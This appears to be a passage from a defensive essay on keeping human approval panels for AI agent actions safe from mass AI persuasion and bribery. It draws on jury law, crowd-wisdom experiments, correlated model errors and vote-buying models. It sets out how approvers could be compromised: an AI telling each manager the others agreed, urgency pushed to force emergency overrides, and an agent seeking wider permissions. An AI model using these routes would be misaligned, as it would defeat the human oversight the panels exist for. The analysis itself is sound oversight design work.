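Who gets to dismiss approvers also matters. Suppose the company draws six people from the pool in which 40% are compromised, and lets the requester strike three of them without giving a reason. A requester who knows which ones are compromised can get a wholly compromised panel whenever at least three of the six are compromised, which happens 46% of the time. In court, the opposing side can also strike jurors. A company could allow dismissals, as well as refusals to serve, only for stated reasons that an outsider checks.

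### When no venue is untouched

In *Rideau*, the Court could require jurors who hadn't seen the film because the station's broadcast didn't reach other parishes. If managers, bankers and regulators in many countries have all talked to the same AI system, there may be nowhere to find approvers who haven't. Courts also don't always move a trial when they could. Venue changes are rare in death-penalty cases despite highly negative coverage, according to Palo Alto University's *Extra! Extra! Read all about it*.

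A less affected pool can still be worth using. If 60% of the company's managers are compromised and 40% of its bank's staff are, drawing the three approvers from the bank cuts the risk that all three are compromised from about 22% to 6.4%. The company could compare the pools by asking both the same questions, much as Skilling's experts compared attitudes in Houston with those in other cities. But it shouldn't let the requester choose the new pool, or it will recreate the judge shopping that federal courts have struggled to stop.

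Delaying the decision might help if the persuasion stops in the meantime, since the effect of a single AI conversation mostly fades within months. But Enron stayed in the news for the four years before Skilling's trial, and an AI campaign could also continue while the request is pending.

A court eventually has to try the defendant or let him go, but a company can postpone an irreversible action until it has approvers it trusts, provided waiting does no serious harm. It can also ask narrower questions, as Bagg's oversight juries would, such as whether an agent exceeded its payment limit in testing.

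### Looking for influence that people don't notice

If approvers can't report their own bias, a screen has to use other evidence. The most direct is what approvers have read and which AI systems they have used. A company could check its own records for work accounts, but not for personal phones. Looking only for inflammatory material would miss a lot, because in *Methodological considerations in pretrial publicity research*, a 1998 experiment, factual stories biased mock jurors as much as emotional ones. Exposure doesn't prove influence either, since many opponents in the AI experiments did not change sides.

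A company could also compare managers' decisions with their earlier ones. Suppose 30% of managers approved a mock request to widen an agent's permissions last year, and 55% approve a similar one this year. If approvals rose from 30% to 70% among managers who use a particular assistant every day, and stayed at 30% among the rest, the company should investigate the assistant. It would still need to rule out other explanations, such as training that only the daily users received. The mock requests should be difficult, since a biased approver may still judge easy ones correctly.

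A comparison like this can show that something has changed the group without showing whom it affected. The company could then stop drawing panels from that group for requests about AI agents, but this would also exclude people the assistant never influenced.

The people who run the screen may also have heard the campaign. In both *Skilling* and *Tsarnaev*, the Supreme Court considered the trial judge well placed to gauge the publicity's effect on jurors because he lived where it appeared. The same publicity could have affected him. A company could have an outside institution write the questions and mark the answers, ideally one whose staff don't use the same AI systems.

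Even a careful screener can't always distinguish manipulation from learning. A manager may have started approving more requests because she read sound test results, and excluding her would make the panel worse. When the screen flags someone, the company can ask which facts changed their mind and have another person verify those facts.

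## Limiting the information approvers share

Screening removes approvers whom a campaign may have influenced. A company can also limit what the remaining approvers read and hear, especially anything that reaches all of them. Information can reach approvers at several stages of a decision, and each stage needs its own restriction.

| Stage | What the approvers may share | Restriction that acts there |
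|---|---|---|
| Before appointment | News, office talk, an AI assistant they use every day | None, except choosing other people |
| From appointment to decision | New publicity, approaches from outsiders | Sequestration |
| The case file | Documents that the requester wrote or selected | A fixed file that opponents can add to |
| Advisers and software | One consultant's summary, one assistant's answers | Separate advisers, or software that only finds documents |
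| Conversation | The views of whoever speaks first | Written judgements before discussion |
| The vote | Knowledge of how the others voted | A private vote |

### How courts isolate jurors

A court that fully sequesters a jury usually keeps the jurors together in a hotel for the whole trial. Guards limit what the jurors see in the media and keep reporters away. Under partial sequestration, jurors sleep at home but stay together and away from outsiders during the trial day. North Carolina allows both and leaves the choice to the judge, as the law professor Jeff Welty explains in *Jury Sequestration*. Appeal courts there have upheld refusals to sequester where the defendant could only speculate that publicity might affect the jurors.

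Other places have stricter rules. Missouri requires sequestration in death-penalty cases, and Canada requires it for every jury during deliberations. Canadian courts rarely sequester juries before then, partly because trials last so long, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Steering Committee on Justice Efficiencies and Access to the Justice System*. This leaves jurors exposed to outside influence during the trial. The committee cites New Zealand's Law Commission, which noted that someone determined to influence a verdict might not wait for deliberations to begin.

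Sequestration is expensive. Welty reports that it cost an estimated $360,000 for the jury that tried Casey Anthony and nearly $3 million for O. J. Simpson's. Jurors live apart from their families, without television or uncensored newspapers, and Simpson's jurors rebelled against the restrictions. The National Center for State Courts advises sequestering juries only in the most serious cases and for the shortest possible time.

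There is little evidence on whether sequestration improves verdicts. New York used to require it for deliberating juries in all criminal cases, but relaxed the rule in 1995 for all but the most serious ones. Judges there now decide case by case, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *U.S. District Court Policy*. The state saved more than $1.85 million in about two years after the change, and the predicted increase in mistrials did not happen. But a count of mistrials doesn't include cases where jurors were influenced and nobody noticed. Sequestration could also make verdicts worse, because a juror who is desperate to go home may give in to the majority.

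ABA Journal's *US judge says he can't afford to sequester jurors in gang case* reports that a federal judge in New York agreed the jury needed protection but said the court could not afford to sequester it. He kept the jurors' identities secret instead. Anonymity protects jurors from threats, but not from what they might see in the news.

A company could easily isolate three managers for an afternoon, and that may be long enough to check a payment. Reviewing the release of a model's weights might take weeks, and few managers would agree to be isolated in a hotel for that long. Isolation also cannot undo earlier exposure, such as a juror's exposure to pretrial publicity or a manager's months of conversations with an AI system.

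### Jurors who look things up

Courts that let jurors go home rely on telling them not to do their own research, and often have no way to tell whether they obey. An Australian judge aborted a trial during deliberations because a juror had brought in a research paper on sexual assault downloaded from the internet. The court found out only because a sheriff came across the paper while tidying the jury room, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Should Juries Be Sequestered More Often in Australia?*

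AI tools may make this worse. A juror who asks a chatbot what negligence means gets a confident answer that may rely on another state's law or on invented cases, and neither side's lawyers can challenge it. National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026), which advises defence lawyers, reports no known civil verdict overturned for this reason but suggests that such misconduct has gone undetected. It recommends asking prospective jurors about their use of AI and naming AI tools in the judge's instructions, because jurors may not think of using a chatbot as "internet research".

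There seems to be no survey of how many jurors consult AI during a trial. The known cases are anecdotes, and some are unproven. CBS News' *Lindsay Clancy's attorney requests investigation into holdout juror* (2026) reports that defence lawyers asked a judge to question a juror about his alleged use of a phone during deliberations. AI use before a trial is easier to document. After a jury failed to agree in the trial of a man accused of starting the Pacific Palisades fire, one juror said she talked to ChatGPT all the time (Thubron, *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs*, 2026). Using AI before a trial isn't misconduct, but an instruction given when the trial starts comes too late to affect that use.

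A company has more control than a court over the devices its approvers use at work. It could give each approver a laptop that holds the case file and has no internet connection, though they would still have their own phones in the evening.

### What happens when people see each other's answers

Approvers can also influence one another. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested a very mild form of this influence with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for close estimates. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing.

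Students who saw other people's answers gave more similar answers themselves, but the groups' collective estimates did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of answers, or outside it. Even so, these students became more confident than those who had not seen anyone else's answers.

The researchers explain the first result with a simple identity, in which every error is squared:

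error of the group's average = average error of its members − variety of their answers

Suppose three managers estimate how much a faulty AI agent could cost the company, and the true figure is $10 million. They estimate $4 million, $12 million and $20 million, an average of $12 million. In squared millions, the group's error is 4, which equals the members' average error (about 46.7) minus the variety of their estimates, measured as the average squared distance from $12 million (about 42.7). If they compare notes and all settle on $12 million, the members' average error falls to 4 and the variety to zero, so the group's error is still 4. But their reports would then show three matching figures instead of a wide spread, and readers could no longer see that the cost is very uncertain.

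Seeing other people's answers can make a group's estimate more accurate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked groups of 40 people to guess things like the number of sweets in a jar. In one arrangement, each person saw the average answer of four others, and everyone had the same number of connections. After two rounds of revision, the error of the group's average had fallen from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, with improvements in 12 of the 13 groups. The error barely changed among people who revised their answers alone.

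The range of answers narrowed, as it had in Zurich, but accuracy improved. People whose first guesses were poor tended to revise them more, so the better guessers pulled the average towards the truth.

In the other arrangement, one central person saw the average of the other 39 people's answers, and they saw only the central person's answer. The group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the central person's answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it pulled the group away. Choosing the best guesser for the central role would not have helped much, because people who did well on one question were hardly more likely to do well on the next. Real expertise is probably more consistent than skill at guessing how many sweets there are. But a panel that defers to one senior manager resembles this arrangement, and an attacker would need to persuade only that manager.

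Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) help to reconcile these findings in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and concluded that the effect depends on the combination of the network's shape and the spread of people's first answers. This is discouraging for a company facing mass persuasion, because if a campaign has pushed everyone's first answer in the same direction, the approvers have little accurate opinion to learn from, even if they are all equally connected.

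### Why a yes-or-no vote is different

Approvers have to accept or refuse, and Becker, Guilbeault and Smith found in *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) that social influence tends to enlarge the majority in yes-or-no decisions, whether or not the majority is right. A group's average estimate can even become more accurate while more of its members vote the wrong way.

Suppose five approvers should refuse a request if the chance of serious harm is above 5%. The true chance is 6%, but they estimate 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 7%, an average of 4%, so three of them would approve. After they share their estimates, most of them move towards the average, giving 3%, 4%, 4%, 6% and 4%. The new average, 4.2%, is slightly closer to the true chance, but four of them would now approve. If approval requires four votes, sharing the estimates has led the group to approve a request it would have correctly refused.

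Approvers can influence each other even when their answers are anonymous. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, participants saw only an anonymous summary of other people's answers, yet they changed their own substantially, including on questions of pure logic. Their final accuracy depended heavily on how misleading the question was. An attacker will try to make a bad request misleading, which is a reason to record each approver's judgement before showing them anyone else's.

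### A private first vote and a later discussion

A private first vote stops a compromised approver from influencing colleagues before they have reached a view. Suppose three approvers must all consent, and each has an independent 10% chance of being compromised. If they vote on a bad request without talking, and only compromised approvers consent, it passes 0.1% of the time. If they talk first, and each uncompromised approver has a 30% chance of being won over when anyone on the panel is compromised, it passes about 3.1% of the time. This ignores the chance that the others change the compromised approver's mind, which would lower the figure.

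Discussion also has benefits. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, describes an experiment with a live audience in which small groups agreed on answers after talking for about a minute. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of 1,400 people answering alone. When individuals answered again after the discussion, their average was even more accurate than the groups' average. This supports ending with a second private vote instead of asking the panel for a consensus, although the experiment didn't include an attacker.

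The company must then decide how much the first vote counts. It could require all three approvers to consent both times, so that discussion could lead to a refusal but could not reverse one. That would keep the risk in the example at 0.1% or less. But if each honest approver misunderstands and refuses 10% of proper requests, 27% of proper requests would fail on the first vote. The company could instead let the second vote decide and have someone outside the panel check the reasons of anyone who changed from refusal to consent.

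### AI assistants as a shared source

Approvers who write their judgements separately may still have consulted the same AI assistant. In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what these people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

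This early result dates from when language models were much weaker, and it concerns opinions on a general question. *The AI's Poker Face*, a more recent experiment described earlier, also found that opinions moved when nobody had told the AI to persuade. An approver who asks an assistant to help write up her reasons is in much the same position as Jakesch's participants, so the assistant's help could change the independent view that the write-up is meant to record.

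Giving each approver an assistant from a different supplier has limited benefit, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model scored 90.5%.

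Suppliers' names are also a poor guide to which models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a model from Google with one from the company Writer. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although neither company had publicly described a direct link between them. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so upgrading every assistant could make the panel's advice less varied. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that models from OpenAI and Anthropic share some confident errors, but the result rested on only 12 shared errors and was not statistically significant.

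A company can test its own assistants on mock requests, using the measure from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). The measure takes the cases where at least one of two models is wrong and finds the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For example, if at least one assistant errs on 20 requests and both make the same error on 12 of them, the score is 60%. The company should compare the faults the assistants missed as well as their verdicts, because two wrong verdicts on a yes-or-no question always match.

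These studies measure unintentional mistakes on exam-style questions. An attacker who had tampered with one supplier's model would not automatically control another's, so using models from different suppliers may protect better against sabotage than against ordinary error.

### No assistant, several assistants or a search tool

Approvers who work without an assistant avoid one shared source of error but have to read everything themselves. That is reasonable for a forty-page file, but with four thousand pages of an agent's activity logs, they would probably miss things or secretly use the assistants on their phones.

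Suppose the company allows assistants, and each one wrongly recommends approving 5% of bad requests. If three approvers share one assistant and always follow its advice, they will all approve 5% of bad requests. If they use assistants from three suppliers and the assistants' errors are independent, they will all approve only 0.0125%, which is 400 times lower. But if the second assistant errs in 60% of the cases where the first does, and the third errs in 80% of the cases where both others do, they will all approve 2.4%, so using three suppliers only about halves the risk.

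The company could also give everyone the same assistant but restrict it to retrieving documents. An approver could ask for every payment above $50,000 and get the original records, with no summary or recommendation. This removes most of the assistant's opportunity to argue, but it could still mislead everyone by leaving records out. A complete numbered index would let approvers look for gaps, and a second search program could repeat some of the searches to check for omissions. Limiting the length and speed of the assistant's messages is a weaker alternative, since the slowed AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments still changed people's minds.

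For an irreversible action, it seems safest to allow approvers only the search tool until the first vote. They could then use assistants from different suppliers to look for faults they had missed. The assistants' advice could still mislead them, but the company would have a record of what each approver thought before receiving it.

### A review procedure

Suppose a company's AI agent can make payments of up to $10,000, and its finance department wants to raise the limit to $1 million. The company could handle the request like this:

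1. A clerk from outside the finance department assembles the file and lets a critic of the request add documents. The clerk then closes the file and gives every approver an identical copy.
2. The company draws three approvers and forbids contact with the requester. They send questions to the clerk in writing, and all three see the answers.
3. Each approver votes alone and writes down their reasons, including what would change their mind.
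4. The clerk releases all three statements at the same moment, and the approvers discuss them.
5. They vote again in private and explain any change. The company keeps both sets of votes and reasons.

In the first vote, two approvers consent because the agent made no errors in 3,000 test payments. The third refuses because none of the tests involved a supplier whose bank details had recently changed. During the discussion, the other two search the test records and find that she is right. Both refuse in the second vote, and comparing it with the first shows that the discussion corrected their mistake.

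If she had instead consented and written only that her colleagues seemed confident, the record would show that she changed her mind without citing a new fact. The company would then have a reason to stop before raising the limit. The written reasons can also reveal that approvers drew on a common source, for example if all three give the same unusual argument and it isn't in the file.

Each restriction may also keep out something the approvers need.

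| Restriction | Useful evidence it might exclude | How to let it back in |
|---|---|---|
| Closed file | A fault that someone discovers the next day | Reopen the file and repeat the first vote |
| No contact with the requester | An evasive answer that a live conversation would expose | One recorded hearing with all the approvers and a critic present |
| No outside reading | News that the same agent failed at another company | Ask the clerk to verify it and add it to the file |
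| No assistant that gives opinions | A pattern in the logs that people overlook | Use assistants after the first vote |
| No discussion before the first vote | A colleague's knowledge of a technical point | Discussion, followed by the second vote |

The clerk becomes a shared source too, since all three approvers depend on the same person to assemble the file and pass on answers. Letting a critic add documents limits the clerk's influence. An index of everything the clerk left out, with reasons, would also limit it, and any approver could challenge an omission. An attacker who wanted to block a request might keep submitting new documents to force repeated votes, so the clerk could reopen the file only for evidence that bears on what the approvers said would change their minds.

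## What it costs an attacker to compromise a panel

Most defences raise an attacker's costs, but the increase depends on the cost of persuading one more person. The models here are illustrations, because nobody has measured what it costs to persuade a real approver or how often an attempt succeeds.

### A budget for reaching the pool

Suppose a company draws three approvers at random from 200 managers, and all three must consent. An attacker must do all the persuading before the draw and wants an even chance of compromising the panel. Each attempt to persuade a manager has a 90% chance of success.

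For all three approvers to be compromised half the time, about 79% of the pool must be compromised, because 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is about one half. That is 159 managers. Since one approach in ten fails, the attacker has to approach about 176. More generally, if N is the size of the pool, k the number of consents required, s the success rate and q the chance the attacker wants:

approaches needed = N × q^(1/k) / s

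The attacker's total cost is the number of approaches multiplied by c, the cost of one approach. If the same three managers always served, the attacker would approach only those three and would succeed 73% of the time.

| Cost per approach | Known panel of three | Random draw from 200 | Added by the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $30,000 | $1.76 million | $1.73 million |
| $100 | $300 | $17,600 | $17,300 |
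| $1 | $3 | $176 | $173 |

An attacker who has to send a person to befriend each manager might pay about the first price. An AI system that talks to all of them might bring the cost near the last price, where the draw adds almost nothing. Enlarging the pool doesn't help much, since at $1 each a pool of 20,000 managers would cost the attacker about $17,600.

Designers of blockchain committees often assume that an attacker can't wait for the draw and then compromise the members chosen. *Blockchain Scalability and Security* (Mariani, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each computer an attacker controls costs money, so the attacker can afford only a limited number however large the pool grows. It also assumes that taking over a committee takes longer than the committee needs to decide. If the second assumption fails, the attacker can wait for the draw and pay for three approaches instead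 of 176.

The only published estimate of what AI persuasion costs is $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*). The estimate includes the cost of getting voters to engage with the chatbot, which most persuasion experiments leave out because they pay people to take part. An attacker who controlled an assistant that managers already used would avoid much of that cost.

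At those prices, persuading 159 managers would cost roughly $7,600 to $11,800. But the attacker probably couldn't persuade that many. In one of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot increased support for a policy by only about 13 percentage points, so most people's answers stayed the same. The models Chen and colleagues tested were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, whereas the newer ones Hackenburg and colleagues tested were more persuasive than expert humans.

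### What a larger budget cannot buy

If each approach succeeds only 20% of the time, the formula gives 794 approaches, but there are only 200 managers. Approaching each manager once gives a 0.8% chance of compromising the panel, assuming successes are independent. The chance would be the same if the attacker knew the three approvers' names. Once an attacker can approach everyone, the draw adds no protection, and the defence depends on each person's resistance.

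If each approach succeeds with probability s and the attacker needs k consents, the chance of getting them all is at most s^k, so requiring more consents lowers that maximum. With a 90% success rate, requiring five consents instead of three raises the number of approaches needed only from 176 to 194. With seven required, an attacker who approaches the whole pool still has only a 48% chance.

The attacker can get round this limit if the successes are correlated. If a message persuades either everyone or nobody, a 20% success rate gives a 20% chance of compromising the panel instead of 0.8%.

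An attacker could also approach the same managers repeatedly. If every new attempt had an independent 20% chance of persuading a manager, eight rounds would persuade 83% of the pool and give the attacker a 58% chance of compromising the panel. At $1 an approach, this would cost $1,600. Managers who had resisted seven arguments would probably be harder to persuade with an eighth, so this estimate overstates the attacker's chance.

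### Rotation during a long campaign

A campaign that continues for months can win some people over while others change their minds back. Suppose that each month it persuades 10% of the serving approvers who aren't yet compromised, and 5% of the compromised ones recover. The compromised share settles at two-thirds, because 10% of the remaining third equals 5% of the two-thirds.

Rotation adds another flow, because some approvers leave each month and newcomers replace them. Let a be the monthly persuasion rate, b the recovery rate, T the average term in months, and p0 the share of newcomers who are already compromised. If x is the compromised share among serving approvers, it stops changing when:

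a(1 − x) − bx + (p0 − x)/T = 0

Solving for x gives:

steady compromised share = (a + p0/T) / (a + b + 1/T)

The last two columns of the table show the chance that three approvers are all compromised, treating them as independent.

| Average term | Share if newcomers are clean | Share if half are compromised | Panel risk, clean newcomers | Panel risk, half compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 67% | 67% | 30% | 30% |
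| 12 months | 43% | 61% | 7.9% | 22% |
| 6 months | 32% | 58% | 3.1% | 19% |
| 1 month | 9% | 52% | 0.07% | 14% |

Six-month terms cut the panel risk to about a tenth of its level without rotation, provided no newcomers are compromised. If half the newcomers are compromised, even monthly terms only halve the risk, and no term length can bring the compromised share below 50%.

Mass persuasion makes uncompromised newcomers unlikely. If the campaign persuades managers waiting to serve as easily as those already serving, two-thirds of the newcomers are compromised too, and rotation doesn't change the risk. If it persuades a larger share of the waiting managers, perhaps because they haven't been trained to spot it, rotation increases the risk.

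The result also depends heavily on how fast people recover. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale over five weeks, a drop of 43%. If compromised approvers recovered at that pace, the recovery rate b would be about 0.5 a month and the compromised share without rotation would be 17%. But an average effect can shrink without many individuals changing their answers, and a continuing campaign may stop people from recovering.

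### Attackers who move from target to target

Computer scientists have studied a similar contest between infection and recovery. In *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) consider an attacker who can control only a limited fraction of a network's machines at any moment but can move between them, and so may infect every machine over time.

Their defence restarts an infected machine from read-only memory, which the attacker can't alter, and gives it new random numbers that the attacker can't predict. In the rotation equation, this is like replacing an approver with someone who is certain not to be compromised. People have no read-only copy of their earlier judgement, so a company has to hope that the next manager is unaffected.

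The defence also requires recovery to be at least as fast as infection. Otherwise the whole network eventually becomes infected, which Ostrovsky and Yung call "a hopeless case". They think it reasonable to assume that a virus becomes noticeable if it stays long enough, but a sincerely persuaded manager may show no signs of compromise.

Another part of their method transfers better. The machines hold pieces of a secret, and anyone with enough pieces can reconstruct it. To stop an attacker from collecting enough pieces over time, the machines regularly replace them all with new pieces of the same secret and erase the old ones. Pieces stolen before a replacement can't be combined with pieces stolen after it.

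A company can do something similar by making consents expire. Suppose a request needs consent from three managers and stays open for three months, and each consent counts as soon as a manager gives it. The attacker could persuade one manager in January and another in March, after the first has begun to have doubts. If all three have to confirm their consent on the same day, the attacker has to keep them all persuaded at once.

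### Bribes that cost almost nothing

Requiring more people to vote does not necessarily make approvals more expensive to buy. Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, shows that buying them can be nearly free if the briber can see the votes and promise extra money for a decisive one.

In his example, three neighbours own a green area that a developer wants to buy cheaply. The sale needs two votes and would leave each neighbour worse off by, say, $10,000. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote is decisive. The table shows one neighbour's gain or loss.

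| How the other two vote | If this neighbour votes no | If this neighbour votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | $0 | Gains $0.01 |
| One yes, one no | $0 | Gains $0.01, after $10,000 in compensation |
| Both yes | Loses $10,000 | Loses $9,999.99 |

In every row, each neighbour is a penny better off voting yes, so all three do. No single vote is then decisive, and the developer gets the land for three cents in bribes. A single owner would have demanded at least $10,000. Talking beforehand doesn't help the neighbours unless they can make an enforceable agreement, because each would still gain by breaking a promise to vote no.

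The trick works under any voting rule short of unanimity. If all three neighbours had to agree, each yes would be decisive once the others had said yes, and the developer would have to pay $30,000. This is a strong reason to require all three approvers to consent to an irreversible action. But it also makes blocking cheap, because one refusal is enough. An attacker who wants to stop a company from suspending an AI agent could promise each approver a token sum for refusing, plus full compensation if hers is the only refusal. All three would refuse, so the attacker would owe only the token sums.

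Bribing every member of a panel can cost less than bribing a bare majority. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) considers three members who would each lose a different, privately known amount if a proposal passed. If every amount from zero to $10,000 is equally likely, a buyer who bribes only two members must pay $10,000 each, or $20,000 in total, to be certain of winning. Bribing all three costs slightly more than $2,963 each, or about $8,900 in total. Members accept smaller bribes when all three are offered one, because each is less likely to cast the deciding vote.

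When a committee and the number of votes it requires grow in proportion, the cost of bribing it therefore grows more slowly than its size, unless the vote must be unanimous. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, finds a similar problem in blockchains, where a small participant barely affects whether an attack succeeds and bears little of the damage.

The cost of an attack also depends on when and under what conditions the attacker pays. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes bribes for following instructions from bribes paid only if the attack succeeds. A third kind, which Ethereum Blog (2015) describes as allowing a "costless takeover", is paid only if the attack fails. It targets systems that reward voters for siding with the majority. The attacker promises anyone who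 votes the attacker's way and loses more than the reward they missed. Voters then earn more by voting that way whichever side wins, so everyone does it and the attacker owes nothing. A company could create a similar weakness by judging approvers on how often they agree with their colleagues.

### What secret votes change

The developer can't reward decisive votes without knowing who cast them. Dal Bó calculates that if the developer sees only whether the sale went through, the cheapest way to be sure of winning is to compensate two neighbours in full, for about $20,000 instead of three cents.

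Publishing the vote count can undo some of this protection. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025), in *B-Privacy*, studied online organisations whose members have different numbers of votes. If one member has 1.2 votes and everyone else has one, a total ending in .2 shows which side that member took. Bribery is cheapest when an organisation publishes every vote and most expensive when it announces only the winner. Adding small random errors to the published totals, while still announcing the right winner, made bribery about four times as expensive when at least five voters would have had to switch to change the result.

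On a small panel, the result may reveal the votes. If all three approvers must consent and the company approves a request, everyone knows how each of them voted. If the request is rejected, secrecy can still hide who refused. With a 2-of-3 rule, the company can hide more by announcing only the decision. An approver who wants the bribe may still find a way to prove how she voted. *Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes with randomly drawn jurors, acknowledges that secrecy does not stop jurors from choosing to reveal their votes.

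Public votes have an advantage when approvers answer to someone. If a manager would lose her job for approving a bad payment, a briber has to compensate her for that risk even if her vote isn't decisive. Dal Bó recommends secret votes unless this pressure is strong and comes from people who can tell a good decision from a bad one. But if a campaign has also persuaded the manager's boss, a public vote could expose her to punishment for refusing.

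### Why persuasion follows different rules

The neighbours who took the developer's offer still thought the sale was a terrible idea, but they voted for it because each expected his vote to make no difference. A sincerely persuaded approver would vote yes even if hers were the deciding vote. She expects no payment, so hiding her vote from the attacker would not change how she votes.

To persuade a panel on the merits, an attacker must change enough minds to meet the threshold, and promising a bribe that the attacker never has to pay can't do that. The cheap bribes in these models are therefore a poor guide to the cost of sincere persuasion.

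An attacker could still use part of the method by persuading approvers that their votes don't matter. The union leader Jimmy Hoffa avoided conviction in a 1962 trial and later went to prison for jury tampering. Louis-Sidois and Musolff suggest in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (2019) that he was trying to convince jurors he had already bought the jury. An AI system could tell each of three managers that the other two have agreed, without offering money or defending the request. The company can counter this by collecting the first votes privately and reminding each approver that one refusal will stop the request.

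Appeals also hinder bribery more than mass persuasion. *Accord* points out that a briber whose victim keeps appealing has to buy a majority on every panel that hears the case. With panels of 3, 7 and 15 members, that would mean bribing 14 people instead of two. An attacker who had already persuaded most of the pool would not need to buy any more votes.

### The chance that someone reports the attack

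Approaching more people gives more of them a chance to report it. If each person approached has an independent chance d of reporting, the chance of at least one report after M approaches is:

1 − (1 − d)^M

If each person approached has a 1% chance of reporting it, approaching three people leads to at least one report 3% of the time, and approaching 176 people does so 83% of the time. Drawing the panel at random can therefore protect it even when each approach takes few resources, because the attacker has to approach more people and risk a report from each.

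Suppose one report is enough to stop the request and each approach still succeeds 90% of the time. The table compares the attacker's chance of success against a known panel with their best chance against a panel drawn from 200 managers, when they can choose how many managers to approach.

| Chance that each person reports | Known panel of three | Random draw from 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 0.09% |
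| 1% | 71% | 9.8% |
| 0.01% | 73% | 71% |

At a 5% reporting rate, the attacker's best plan against the draw is to approach only about 60 managers, since approaching more would probably expose the attack. At 0.01%, the attacker can approach everyone, and the draw has almost no effect.

People are more likely to report a bribe than an argument. Mass persuasion may look like ordinary conversation, especially if it happens months before the request and asks for nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that volunteers use texting platforms to hold two-way conversations with many voters. A manager who received one more message about the benefits of AI agents would have little reason to tell anyone. If an assistant made the same case while helping her with a spreadsheet, she might not remember it.

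The formula also overstates the chance of a report if people notice the same things. Suppose the attacker's message has a 10% chance of containing a blunder. If it does, each recipient has a 10% chance of reporting it; otherwise, nobody reports it. The average reporting rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report after 176 approaches is only about 10%, compared with 83% if people report independently.

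A report doesn't always stop an attack. According to Louis-Sidois and Musolff, Hoffa kept making offers after a juror reported an attempted bribe. But stopping every request after a single report would let an attacker who wanted a refusal get one by making a clumsy approach and waiting for someone to complain. Innocent conversations would also cause false alarms. If each of 200 managers had a 1% chance of wrongly reporting one while a request was pending, 87% of requests would draw at least one false report.

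The company could instead ask managers to forward unsolicited arguments about the kinds of request they decide, even if nothing seems wrong, and have someone compare the messages. If forty managers had received the same unusual claim in different words, that would justify postponing the draw, though a single message praising AI agents would be unremarkable.

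## Emergency overrides

Repeating a vote or postponing a draw works only if the request can wait. Suppose a company's AI agent starts paying the same invoice repeatedly at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and suspending it requires the consent of three managers. If each manager independently has an 80% chance of answering the phone at that hour, all three will answer only about half the time, and the payments will continue until they have all consented.

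An *emergency override*, often called break-glass access, lets someone act without the normal approvals when waiting would do harm. An organisation that hasn't planned one may have to improvise, as ICANN did when the pandemic kept its key-holders at home. But an override also gives people another way to take a wrongful action, and it may be much easier than getting the normal approvals.

### A weak route beside a strong one

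Suppose a panel is compromised 0.1% of the time, and one security officer who can bypass it is compromised 10% of the time. The attacker fails only if neither is compromised. If the two are independent, the chance of that is 0.999 × 0.9, or 89.91%, so the attacker succeeds about 10.1% of the time. With P for the panel's chance and e for the officer's:

chance of a wrongful action = 1 − (1 − P) × (1 − e)

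Making the panel ten times safer would only reduce the total from 10.09% to 10.01%. Independence matters little here, because the total must be between the officer's 10% and the sum of the two chances, 10.1%.

Adding officers increases the risk if any of them can act alone. With five such officers, the chance that at least one is compromised is 41%. If two officers on call must agree, the total falls to about 1.1%, or close to 3% if their chances of being compromised have the correlation of 0.2 used earlier. Ordinary fraudsters also exploit overrides. In ACFE's 2026 survey, investigators named override of controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases.

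The company could also let the officer act only when someone else confirms that the panel is unreachable. If the panel is unreachable 2% of the time, an attacker who asks at a random moment succeeds about 0.3% of the time. The protection is much weaker against an attacker who can choose when to ask.

### When the urgency comes from the attacker

An officer who uses the override has to believe that the action is right and that waiting would do harm. The second belief is especially useful to an attacker, because it leads the officer to bypass the people who would have checked whether the action is right. An officer with doubts about a payment may still release it if she thinks there is no time to check.

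The officer deciding on an override will often hear about the emergency from whoever is requesting the override. For example, an AI agent may report a failing system and ask for wider permissions to repair it. The officer can check the report against a source the agent doesn't control, such as a separate monitoring system or a call to a customer.

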